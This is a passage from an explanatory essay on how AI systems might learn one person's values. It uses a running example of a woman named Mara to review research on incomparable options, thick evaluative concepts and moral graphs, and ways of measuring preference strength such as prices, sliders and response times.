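Benavoli and colleagues also simulated a person who could select both options when neither was better on both functions. From 100 choices among 60 options, their model recovered two functions that predicted the same choices as the originals. Because the simulated person had exactly two functions, the test shows that the method can work but not how well it would describe a real person.

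### What the record of choices cannot settle

If the log shows that Mara visited her brother, she may have preferred the visit, picked it arbitrarily, or started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over. Wang argues that a system with only choice data cannot tell these cases apart.

A single choice cannot show whether Mara finds two options equally good or incomparable. A planned series of choices can, because adding a few euros to one option would decide the choice if they were equally good but not if they were incomparable. But the series could not show whether Mara has two sets of weights or has one and is unsure what it is, since both could lead to the same choices.

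A developer could add an "incomparable" button beside the "equal" one, but Wang doubts that most respondents could tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. A system could instead ask Mara whether 20 euros would settle the choice and whether she expects to know more by Friday. Her answers would be more useful than the label, though she might still misjudge herself.

A system also cannot find incomparable options by listing those that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Television may be better than the visit for comfort and worse for family, so both are on the list even if Mara clearly prefers the visit. Two baskets of fruit can both be on the list when she is indifferent between them. The list reflects conflicts between objectives, which Mara can often resolve.

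Wang suggests giving an AI agent several reward models with slightly different weights and letting it register a preference only when they all agree. This would implement the set of utility functions, though Wang has not tested it. If the developer includes too narrow a range of weights, the agent will attribute preferences to Mara that she lacks, and if the range is too wide, it will treat easy choices as hard.

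### Deciding without a ranking

Mara has to do something on Saturday, even if she has no preference. Spizzirri argues in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that a system can keep several objectives separate for a while, but must select one policy when it acts. It can make that choice with hidden weights, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a human, but Spizzirri objects that asking about every decision does not scale.

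There is another argument for a single scale. Suppose a system sends Mara to her brother when the quartet pays less than 20 euros, and to the quartet when it pays more. The system then acts exactly as if it gave each of her functions a weight of one half. Any other fixed cut-off between a charge of 60 euros and a payment of 100 corresponds to a different weighting. If every consistent policy of this kind behaves as though it had weights, the developer might as well choose them openly.

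But those weights describe the system's policy, not Mara's preferences, which fit a cut-off of 80 euros just as well as one of 20. This matters when the system uses what it has stored in other decisions. Equal weights imply that reconciliation is worth 28 units to her. If the system records 28 as her value, it may later recommend a job far from her brother without asking her, although her two functions rank moving and staying in opposite orders.

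A system can also avoid the losing series of swaps without choosing a weight. It only has to keep a record of the options Mara has turned down and never leave her with something worse than one of them, as Chang's account of parity requires.

How the system should handle the choice itself depends on the time available and the stakes. Wang points out that a self-driving car cannot hand every hard choice to its passenger. A coin toss may be fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but it seems wrong for Sartre's student. Mara's system has until Saturday, so it can tell her that her known preferences do not settle the matter, find out when the cellist needs an answer, and keep both options open until then.

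If she decides after thinking it over, she may have formed a new preference instead of discovering an old one. The system should then use her answer in later decisions but not treat her earlier hesitation as a mistake.

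## The view that values are reasons and standards, not amounts

Some philosophers and AI researchers think values are reasons for choosing and standards for judging, and are poorly described as amounts. Suppose Mara decides to visit her brother and, when the system asks why, says that this is what a sister does. Her answer doesn't mention an amount, but a system built on one of the earlier views would turn it into a weight or a priority, or leave the visit unranked. On this view, such a record would miss what she values even if every number in it were right.

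### The experience machine

In 1974 Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces his 1989 version, in which a person enters for the rest of her life and forgets that she entered. Everyone else can enter too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

The machine could give Mara a reconciliation with a brother who looks and talks like hers. His company could bring her more than 3 units of pleasure an hour for fifty years, with no risk that the reconciliation fails. Bentham's sum would then be higher in the machine. But 84% of participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers refused to enter, as did 71% in a later study by Hindriks and Douven. Nozick's explanation, as Kraut (2024) restates it, is that people want contact with a reality beyond their own brains.

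The best reply is that people prefer to leave things as they are. When Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine they were already in the machine, only 13% chose reality, though his sample was small. Weijers asked participants to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life inside, and 55% chose the machine. He also judged that about a third of those who refused Nozick's original offer had ignored its terms, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

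Roger Crisp tried to avoid this bias by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in the machine. Rowland studied a similar comparison and found that more than 90% of people preferred the real life for a stranger, but they had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good.

These results weaken Nozick's case against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. A critic of hedonism has to infer what is good for everyone from what most people care about, whereas a value learning system only has to learn what Mara cares about. About 45% of Weijers's participants still chose reality for the stranger, and if Mara would too, a model that records only how experiences feel will misrepresent her values. A model built from her trade-offs can do better, because those can include how many hours with a perfect imitation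 of her brother she would give up for an hour with him.

### The order of good and bad years

In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman compares two lives whose good and bad moments add up to the same total but come in a different order. One goes from a deprived childhood to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other goes from a blissful childhood and early triumphs to misery in old age. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better, and he concludes that the value of a life is not the sum of the value of its moments.

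Velleman doubts that people care about timing itself. This counts against keeping the sum and giving later years more weight, which in reinforcement learning would mean a discount factor above 1. He imagines a politician who can have ten years of success in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman suspects the politician will be indifferent if he knows nothing else about the two careers. He will care once he learns that the later decade would follow a long climb and the earlier one would come just before a collapse.

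In another example, ten unhappy years of marriage lead either to a divorce and a happy second marriage, or to happiness for the original couple. Even if each day is equally good in both lives, Velleman thinks the second outcome redeems the bad years, because they become the foundation of the later happiness. Mara might feel the same about her estrangement. A new friend could give her the same ten hours of company a year as her brother, at the same 3 units an hour. A system that stored only the total of 150 units would count the friend as a full replacement for him.

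One reply is that a life's story matters only when it affects how the life feels to the person living it. *Well-Being and Time*, a defence of adding up good and bad with the same title as Velleman's paper, takes this view. Mara might enjoy her brother's company more because of the years without it, and the system could record this as greater intensity. Velleman's examples rule this out by making the moments equally good, so a defender of the sum has to say that readers don't really accept that condition. Velleman answers that people who prefer the improving life would say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse, not that its best years are better. He relies on intuition, not a survey, and claims only that this judgement is reasonable.

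The National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010) raises the question of whether talk about narrative adds anything that other terms could not express as well. Desire is an obvious alternative, since Mara has long wanted her brother back and a new friend would leave that wish unfulfilled. Velleman considers a case in which the unhappy spouse always had an equally strong wish to start again with someone else, so each ending fulfils one wish and frustrates the other. He still prefers the ending in which years of effort pay off.

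### Adjusting pleasure for truth and desert

The philosopher Fred Feldman tries to answer such objections without giving up hedonism. He builds his theory on attitudinal pleasure, which means being pleased that something is the case. Mara could be pleased that her brother has forgiven her while she sits in a cold station with a headache. According to a review of his 2004 book, *Pleasure and the Good Life*, the intensity of the attitude matters on this theory, not the intensity of any sensation.

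A pleasure of this kind has an object, which may be true or false, and may or may not deserve to please anyone. Feldman can therefore adjust the value of each pleasure for truth or for desert. Suppose a pleasure in something false counts for a tenth as much as a pleasure in something true:

value = intensity × duration × truth factor

Five years of her brother's company are worth 150 to Mara, and five equally pleasant years with the imitation are worth 15. A desert factor would work the same way and could make pleasure in a rival's injury count for less than pleasure in a friend's recovery.

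With these numbers, the imitation would tie with her real brother if it lasted ten times as long. If Mara would refuse it however long it lasted, the factor has to be 0. The formula also gives no value to anything she doesn't enjoy. Suppose her brother forgave her and died before he could tell her. She would get no pleasure from his forgiveness, so the formula would give it a value of 0, although she may want him to forgive her whether or not she ever finds out. A hedonist can reply that forgiveness she never hears about does her no good. But a system meant to record what she values, and not only what benefits her, would miss this desire if it used the formula.

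There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding dimensions. The truth factor is a response to Nozick, the desert factor is a response to the complaint that some pleasures are base, and Velleman's examples would require another factor for a pleasure's place in a story. A developer can add each factor after a philosopher has identified the need for it, but the formula doesn't help the developer find the next one.

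### Judging desires by their worth

In 1977 Charles Taylor distinguished two ways people judge their own desires. In weak evaluation, a person asks which desire is stronger or how to satisfy as many as possible. In strong evaluation, she asks whether a desire is worthy of her, and uses words such as "brave", "petty" or "noble". For example, she may hold back a spiteful remark because she doesn't want to be a spiteful person, and the strength of her spite is then no reason to make it.

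*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) draws on Taylor's work to define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend may want a place that allows them some intimacy, which is a value. She will also check that the restaurant is open, but that criterion is merely instrumental.

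Mara's remark about sisters is a strong evaluation. Suppose the system stores it as 20 extra units for the visit. This fits her choice but leaves out her standard for being a good sister, so the system cannot tell what else should get the 20 units. It might award them for an afternoon at her brother's house in which she ignores him and talks to his wife. It might withhold them from a phone call while he is in hospital. If he asks her to stay away, it might still send her, though Mara may think that a good sister would respect his wishes.

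Such a standard doesn't have to be a protected value. Mara can believe that sisters visit and still stay at home with flu.

### Thick concepts and thick models

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI research. They call preference a thin concept because it only ranks one option above another. Honesty, beauty and health are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. The researchers argue that people construct their preferences from thick concepts and other reasons, so a system that has learned only the preferences is unlikely to generalise to new options in ways a person would endorse.

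Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is too simple to treat each thick concept as a feature, score every option on it and learn the weights, because applying a concept can take a lot of reasoning. Judging whether an action was helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought her closer to it.

They propose to model human decisions in three stages. First, a person evaluates her options separately under each concept. Mara might rank her three options by enjoyment, then by loyalty to her brother, then by whether she keeps her word to the cellist. Second, she commensurates, meaning she combines these rankings as far as she is willing to in that situation, perhaps leaving some pairs unranked. Third, she decides. The earlier views then become different accounts of the second stage, since she could combine her rankings using exchange rates,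 using an order of priority, or only where they all agree.

This is an untested research proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may reveal too little about a person's concepts, and suggest drawing on language models, which learn from text how people use evaluative words. People's stated reasons can also mislead. Some psychologists hold that reasons typically justify actions rather than cause them, so Mara may have gone out of guilt and thought of sisterhood afterwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a justification is still useful to a system designed to act on grounds Mara would endorse.

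In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop the idea into what they call thick models of value. They object that a record of preferences mixes values with addictions, fads and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships leaves the same record whether she is ambitious or afraid of what others think. Values stated in plain text have a different weakness, which is that they can be too vague to guide action. If a developer tells a system to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction does not settle whether the system should give them, refuse, or explain the concepts without the answers.

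A thick model limits what can count as a value, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence without choosing what anyone says. Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to do this:

- The model can accept only criteria that a person sees as part of living well.
- It can require a link to real situations or practices.
- It can check whether a value holds up across different standpoints.
- It can ask whether a new value improves on an old one, for example by correcting something that the old one overlooked.

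Mara's remark would pass the first test if she would visit even with nothing to gain, but not if she only wanted to stay in her mother's will.

Edelman and colleagues also argue that nobody can learn preferences without some theory of values. There are infinitely many pairs of options, so a researcher has to choose a few to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, the researcher must already know to ask about telling hurtful truths or keeping promises under pressure. The economists who selected 126 aspects of well-being for their survey had to make such judgements.

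The argument shows that a learner needs some structure, but not that it needs this one. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Whoever designs the tests also gains some power over the result. A designer who regards television as a bad habit could exclude Mara's evenings of television even if they matter to her.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues have tried one such model with 500 Americans, recruited to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third is about what weapons the rioters of 6 January used.

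GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If she answered with a slogan, it could ask what she had paid attention to when making a similar choice, or what someone she admired would notice. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to keep only the criteria that she saw as more than a means to something else. Several related criteria made up a "values card", which she could edit until she was satisfied.

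A card for Mara might be called "Staying his sister". It might list what to look for: moments when her brother is less guarded, chances to show him that he can still come back, and chances to listen without restarting the old argument.

To connect the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Participants said whether each person had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one or balanced it with something else. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers linked the two cards and labelled the link with the situation it applied to. The linked cards form a moral graph. The researchers then ranked the cards with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to a link if it comes from a card that other links already favour.

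About 97% of participants arrived at a card, and the whole process took a median of 15 minutes. The graph had 85 distinct values and 100 links, with one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and about 89% thought their value's final position was fair. The card "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among people who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can bring out relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts beforehand, though the evidence comes from only one card.

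The stories are a weak point because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Participants were about as likely to endorse cards from other scenarios as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise, but it could also mean the cards are too general to distinguish between the situations. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study does not show how well the graph would guide one.

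For a model of Mara alone, her card is more useful than the graph, because the links depend on other people's votes. The card could help a system judge a letter or a hospital visit that she has never compared with anything. But it contains no amounts, so the system cannot use it to work out how many rehearsals she would miss for one visit. If the card conflicts with another one about keeping her word, the system still needs an exchange rate, an order of priority or a decision from her.

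### Types of value

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that different psychological mechanisms carry different values, and that these values generalise differently. He mentions people who are vegan for their health, people who are vegan on ethical grounds, and people with allergies to animal proteins. All three might order the same dinner every night. But a new medical study could change what the health vegan eats, and meat grown without killing animals might tempt the ethical vegan, while neither would make animal protein safe for the person with the allergy.

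Miller lists other differences between types of value. People treat some values as open to trade-offs and others as fixed. They exaggerate some in public, such as political ideals, but have little reason to exaggerate a preference for window seats. Aversions to certain foods might settle by the age of ten, while religious belief may be unstable in adolescence. A system given a value's type could make better predictions from fewer examples. Miller supports this mainly with the general finding in cognitive psychology that categories help people learn and predict, and he offers no experiment with a value model.

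A common reply is that a utility function can represent all these differences if the descriptions of the outcomes are rich enough. It can give a low score to a dinner that breaks a person's religious rule and a high score to the same dinner for someone who doesn't follow that rule. On this view, the system doesn't need a label such as "religious taboo" if the label never changes a choice. Miller agrees that the label would be pointless unless it affected how the system learns or decides.

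### What a learner could find

The reply is largely right about representation. A description can include whether Mara's brother is real, so a utility function can rank him above an equally pleasant imitation. A function that scores whole lives can rank an improving life above a declining one. A reward that depends only on the present state cannot do this, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, unless the developer builds the relevant history into the state. Nozick's and Velleman's examples therefore count against adding up pleasant moments, but not against utility functions in general. The reply fails for preferences with gaps, which need several functions, and for strict priorities, which need an ordered list. A utility function also omits Mara's reasons, but a system that only had to choose for her could ignore the difference between two sets of reasons that led to the same choices in every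 possible situation.

Learning is harder, because utility functions flexible enough to represent anything can also fit any behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One function assigns more utility to an apple than to an orange. Another assigns 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Both fit her purchases perfectly, but the second is useless for predicting what she will buy next.

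Suppose a system describes each of Mara's options with 20 yes-or-no details, such as whether her brother is ill and whether she has made a promise. This gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible descriptions. If she makes 640 choices between two options, as each respondent did in the survey with individual weights, she sees at most 1,280 of these descriptions, or about 0.12%. An unrestricted utility function could take any value on the rest. A weighted sum of the details has only 20 weights, and an adjustment for every pair of details adds 190 more numbers. The system could estimate these weights and adjustments, but only by assuming that her values have that form.

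A reason is another way to restrict the possibilities. Suppose Mara's log shows that she visited her brother on three Saturdays while their mother was urging her to go. Three explanations fit equally well, but they lead to different predictions:

| New situation | She wants a reconciliation | She thinks a sister visits | She fears her mother's reproach |
|---|---|---|---|
| He says he will never forgive her, and she believes him | Stays at home | Visits | Visits |
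| Their mother no longer minds | Visits | Visits | Stays at home |
| Her other brother falls ill, and their mother doesn't know | No prediction | Visits him | Stays at home |

The system could not tell these explanations apart however many more ordinary Saturdays it recorded. Mara's remark supports the middle one, and it also lets the system make a prediction about a brother who does not appear in the log.

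Such predictions may not require a thick model. Developers usually build reward models from language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about what people expect of sisters. Such a reward model may generalise sensibly from three visits without a values card, though it would start from what sisters generally do rather than what Mara thinks. To find out whether explicit reasons help, a researcher could train two models on the same person's choices, give only one of them her stated reasons, and compare their predictions in new situations. Klingefjord and colleagues did not make this comparison.

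Mara could also be wrong about why she goes. The system can treat her remark as a hypothesis and ask about cases where the explanations predict different choices. It could first ask whether she would still visit if she believed her brother would never forgive her.

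## Whether choices reveal how strongly a person values something

Asking Mara whether she would still visit her brother if he would never forgive her may show why she goes, but not how much the visit matters to her compared with a rehearsal or a quiet evening. A system that has to give up one of these for another needs to know how much each matters to her, and the easiest evidence to get is the record of her past choices.

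Whitfill and Slocum describe two comparisons in which people's choices misrepresent how strongly they value something. In the first, two chatbot answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer both times. If 99% do so in each case, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both pairs the same difference in reward, ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. A reward model would then treat correcting the spelling as worth as much as removing the dangerous advice.

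How often a person chooses one option over another depends on both the gap in value between them and how much the person's judgment varies. The formula assumes the same variation in every comparison. But when two texts differ by one letter, the person has nothing else to weigh, so their judgment varies little and a tiny advantage settles almost every choice. A gap of 0.046 with a variation of 0.01 produces a choice frequency of 99%, and so does a gap of 46 with a variation of 10.

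Frequencies also become uninformative when preferences are strong, even if the variation is constant. A gap of 7 predicts that Mara picks the better option 99.91% of the time, and a gap of 10 predicts 99.995%. In both cases, she would most likely pick it every time in a hundred repetitions. Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, which is too little to estimate any frequency.

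### What the impossibility theorem covers

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns algorithms that are given only which of two responses to the same prompt a person prefers. Its proof relies on two people who agree about the better response to each prompt but not about which prompt matters more. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these people, because both would give the same answers.

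An appendix to the paper shows that the record doesn't show how much a difference in scores on one prompt counts relative to a difference on another. If a person's preferences between models satisfy the axioms of expected utility, her value for a model is a sum of scores, one for each prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt, or doubling every score on every prompt, changes none of her preferences. But multiplying the scores on a single prompt by ten can reverse her ranking of the models without changing her choices within any prompt.

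The title *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* overstates the paper's result, because a choice between two bundles is also ordinal, and it can show which of two differences in value is larger. Suppose Mara prefers the quartet to television on Saturday, and prefers phoning her brother on Sunday to not phoning him. Questions about either day alone can't show which preference is stronger, so the system offers her a choice between the quartet without the phone call and television with it. If she chooses television with the call, the call adds more for her than the quartet adds over television, provided that neither affects the value of the other.

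With enough questions of this kind, a system could rank all the gaps by size. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes a result from 1955 that, under reasonable assumptions, such a ranking determines a utility function except for the choice of zero and unit.

Gambles can also reveal how strongly a person values something, as in the standard gamble, but here they have to cover more than one prompt. The two people in the proof could agree about every gamble between responses to a single prompt and still want different models. A choice between the quartet for certain and some chance of the phone call would avoid this problem, because it compares an option for Saturday with one for Sunday. Whitfill and Slocum did not try gambles but suggest them for future work.

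Choices can therefore reveal how strongly a person values something if the system offers the right ones, but there are many to offer. Twenty gaps, for example, form 190 pairs, so researchers have looked for signals that give the size of a gap in one answer.

### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum used money to measure how strongly people prefer one chatbot response to another. They hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected more than 25,000 judgments on pairs of responses. For each pair, a labeler marked the better response and gave the most she would be happy to spend to get it instead of the other. Labelers reported that this took 6–10% longer than marking the better response alone. One labeler put a value of 6.34 on getting a full answer about data structures instead of an error message. Another pair, in which both answers explained "nuclear family"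 accurately but one was slightly more formal and informative, got a value of 0.13.

The researchers then fitted scores that make this sum as small as possible:

sum over all judgments of (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and w is what the labeler would pay to get y′ instead of y. If she would pay 10 dollars to remove the dangerous advice and 10 cents to remove the spelling mistake, the best-fitting score gaps are 10 and 0.1, instead of 4.6 for both.

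Whitfill and Slocum tested the payments by comparing two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, and their variant of DPO trains on the payments instead.

| Measure | Trained on picks | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the labeler prefers (401 cases) | 83.29% | 90.27% |
| The same, where the two methods disagree (48 cases) | 33.33% | 91.67% |
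| Gives the preferred response on held-out prompts | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to learning one person's values. Labelers gave picks and payments for three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed only on those prompts. The payments were nearly always right when they changed the result, but they changed it in only 48 of the 401 cases, and picks alone were enough in most of the others. The researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so the advantage of seven percentage points may be somewhat overstated.

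The remaining rows come from training a real language model, and they show less impressive differences. Both versions gave the preferred response about half the time, and both lost more than 90% of their comparisons with GPT-4. The version trained on payments did better where labelers would have paid more, and worse on differences that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, classified as style. This is expected if the payments are accurate, because training on them favors large improvements over small ones.

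Whitfill and Slocum also report that scores trained on payments predicted held-out payments with 55.92% less squared error than scores trained on picks. A method trained on payments should predict payments better, so this shows only that the payments follow a pattern a model can learn, not that they measure how much anyone values the improvement. The paper's other argument against Bradley–Terry, that the payments don't follow the logistic curve in its formula, is weaker. That curve describes the error in a single comparison and implies nothing about how gaps are spread across thousands of different comparisons.

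Whitfill and Slocum used hypothetical payments. They defend this by citing earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments did not differ much, but most of their labelers had probably never paid for a better chatbot answer and so had little experience to draw on.

The method also assumes that each euro is worth the same to a person however much she spends, which is reasonable for small sums but can fail for large ones. If Mara would pay 20 euros for a quartet session and 2,000 euros for reconciliation, the method infers that reconciliation is worth 100 times as much to her. But if the 2,000 euros are her savings, and each of those euros is worth twice as much to her on average as one she would spend on an evening out, the true ratio is 200. She also can't offer more than she has, however much she values reconciliation. Whitfill and Slocum tried an alternative without money, in which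 the labeler sets the value of one improvement at 1 and values the others relative to it. Mara could use an hour of television as her unit.

Finally, the theory models the developer's preferences, with labelers standing in for the developer. When several labelers judged the same small set of responses, they agreed about 67% of the time. One labeler's price is therefore a doubtful guide to what someone else would pay, and a model of Mara would need prices from Mara herself.

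### Sliders

A slider lets a person show how much she prefers an option without putting a price on it. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) asked people to compare videos of a robot serving a drink. The videos varied in the drink served, the robot's speed, and whether it passed over or behind a pan. Participants moved the slider towards the video they preferred, and further for a stronger preference.

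People use sliders differently. One person goes to the end for any clear preference, while another keeps the end for extreme cases. The researchers therefore assumed that

slider position = gap / (α × largest possible gap)

with the position limited to between −1 and 1. The number α is personal. If the largest possible gap is 10 units, a gap of 5 puts the slider at 0.5 for someone with an α of 1, and at the very end for someone with an α of 0.5. The system estimates α together with the person's weights, so it doesn't mistake a bold user of sliders for someone with strong preferences.

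In a driving simulation, learned weights matched the true weights more closely after 20 slider answers (0.86, where 1 is a perfect match) than after 20 three-way choices between the first option, the second and "about equal" (0.77). Two small studies, of 18 and 14 people, had mixed results. In the main test, the system predicted a person's further slider answers better after ten slider answers than after ten three-way choices, but testing on slider answers may have favoured the slider. Participants did not rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher when it had learned from the slider, and they found the three-way choice easier.

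The studies only covered ways to serve a drink, so the largest gap was probably modest, but it would be much larger with Mara's values. If reconciliation is 150 units better than no reconciliation, and her α is 1, the 3 units between the quartet and television would move the slider by 0.02. The slider in the study moved in steps of 0.1, so her preference would look like indifference. If her α were small enough for the slider to register her preference for the quartet, every important choice would put the slider at the end of the scale, which shows only that the gap is at least a certain size. A system could use separate sliders for small and large matters, but it would then need trade-offs between the two groups to connect them.

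### Response times

The time a person takes to decide may show how strongly she prefers an option, without the need for a price or a slider. Psychologists have found that people tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. The standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches the threshold for one of the options. It builds up faster when the gap in value is large. Random noise sometimes carries it to the wrong threshold, and the person picks the option she values less.

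Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version of the model. It leads to the formula

average choice / average decision time = u / a

where u is the gap in value, a is the height of the threshold, and each choice counts as 1 for the first option and −1 for the second. A cautious person has a higher threshold, so she decides more slowly and more consistently. With a threshold of 1, the model predicts:

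| Gap in value | How often she picks the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

From the second row to the third, the choices hardly change, but the decision time falls by almost half. When preferences are strong, decision times could therefore provide information about their strength that choice frequencies don't. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove a general version of this for scores that are weighted sums. As the true weights get larger, the error in the estimated weights grows exponentially if only choices are used, but adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth if the diffusion model is correct.

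Li and colleagues tested their method on three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted the diffusion model to each participant's data and simulated further answers from it. The method that used response times found the participant's best option more reliably than methods that used choices alone. But because the simulated answers came from the diffusion model, the test could not show how often real people depart from it.

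Kaufmann and colleagues used real response times from a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. Because some people are faster than others, they compared times only within the same worker and used the order of the times instead of their length. Response times were still not a useful signal. The workers were also filling in categories and writing justifications, which may have hidden any link between response time and strength of preference. Using workers' own ratings of their preferences as "slight" or "clear" improved the reward model by 0.6 percentage points on a separate benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

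Agreement between workers was the best signal in that study, with an improvement of 3.0 points. But it can't be measured for one person, and it has the same flaw as choice frequency as a measure of strength, because people can all agree about something that matters little to them, such as a spelling mistake.

More recently, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) also use response times. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, they want a model to infer a new person's rewards from a few of her comparisons without further training. They prove that their model will mispredict some people however many comparisons it sees, and argue that response times solve the problem. The proof depends on using a very simple model that has to decode everyone's choices with the same linear rule, though they describe the result as a limit on what comparisons can reveal. The paper assumes that people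 choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with a constant amount of variation, and in that case fitting the formula separately to each person would recover her rewards from enough varied comparisons. The result is therefore as much a reason to use a better model as to time people's answers.

A deeper problem is that response times depend on how easy a difference is to see. A reader can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need a minute to work out that a recommended dose is too high. The diffusion model would then assign the larger difference in value to the spelling mistake, which is worse than treating the two as equal. Li and colleagues subtract a fixed amount of time for taking in the question, but Sawarni and colleagues note that this time may vary from one text to another.

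Mara might also take a long time to choose between the quartet and the visit because she can't rank them. In the diffusion model, a slow choice indicates that two options are almost equal in value, so her delay would imply that she is nearly indifferent, even though this is her hardest decision of the week.

### Ratings of one's own feelings

The system could ask Mara to rate each option from 0 to 10. Suppose she gives television 6, the quartet 8 and reconciliation 10. On these ratings, the step from television to reconciliation is twice the step from television to the quartet, but her choices between gambles imply that it is 50 times as large. She may not have meant anything by this discrepancy, because the scale stops at 10 and she had already given the quartet 8. The importance ratings in the survey with individual weights were similarly compressed.

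Comparing ratings between people is harder still, since one person's 8 may describe the same feeling as another's 6. A model of Mara alone avoids that problem, but she may still use the numbers inconsistently. She might rate a good rehearsal 8 in a week full of rehearsals and 9 after a month without music, even if she enjoyed both equally.

People may also answer a different question from the one the researcher had in mind. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 3,000 Americans and then another 1,500. Each respondent answered a question about their well-being, such as how happy they were or how satisfied with life, and then reported how much weight they had given to different parts of their life, to the past, present and future, and to themselves and other people.

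When the question named no period, respondents thought mostly about the present, but also about the past and, less so, the future. They gave the most weight to themselves, then to their immediate family. The answers differed between groups, so two people with the same score may have been rating different things. Asking about happiness yesterday came much closer to measuring how the person felt at one time, and asking about "family" instead of "personal" well-being shifted the weights strongly towards the family.

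If Mara rates her happiness as 7 on Saturday evening, she may be including the years of estrangement and her mother's health. A system that treated the 7 as the intensity of her feelings that evening would attribute all of that to the quartet. It would do better to ask how she felt while she was playing. The survey relies on people's accounts of how they arrived at their answers, and those accounts may be wrong. But the weights people said they gave to parts of their lives were correlated with the trade-offs from the 2014 survey of well-being, so the accounts were probably not just invented afterwards.

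### Ranking against a reference panel

Replacing the scale with examples can make a rating more stable. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) do this in *VALUEFLOW* for the values expressed in text. For each value, such as benevolence, they took 10,000 texts and had language models rank small groups of them from most supportive to most opposed. They turned the rankings into scores from −10 to 10 with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. They score a new text by having a language model rank it among texts that already have scores.

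Language models agreed more closely when they ranked texts than when they rated them directly. The average variance between different models' scores for the same text was 2.1 with ranking and 12.6 with direct rating. The rankings also matched human labels for 84.2% of pairs, compared with 77.4% for direct ratings.

Language models did almost all of this judging, and people reviewed a score only when at least two of seven models had flagged it as implausible. The score measures how strongly a text supports a value, which may have little to do with how strongly the writer holds that value. Mara's remark that visiting is what a sister does would probably score lower than a gushing birthday card from someone who never visits. Applying the method to her messages would make a language model the external judge of how much her brother matters to her.

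A reference panel could still be useful if Mara supplied it and did the ranking. She could choose ten evenings she remembers well and say where a new one falls among them. That would give the system a steadier order than ratings from 0 to 10, but how much better one evening was than another would remain uncertain. The Plackett–Luce model infers this from how consistently one evening ranks above another, so an evening that is always slightly better than the next would look far better.

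### An experiment with one person

All of these signals are meant to predict which trade-offs a person would make, and an experiment could test whether they do. A researcher could start with 20 small improvements to Mara's week, such as a quartet session instead of television or a taxi instead of the bus. For each one, Mara would choose between the better and the worse option several times on different days while the researcher timed her. She would also set a slider, name a price and rate both options. The researcher would then fit a separate value model to each signal.

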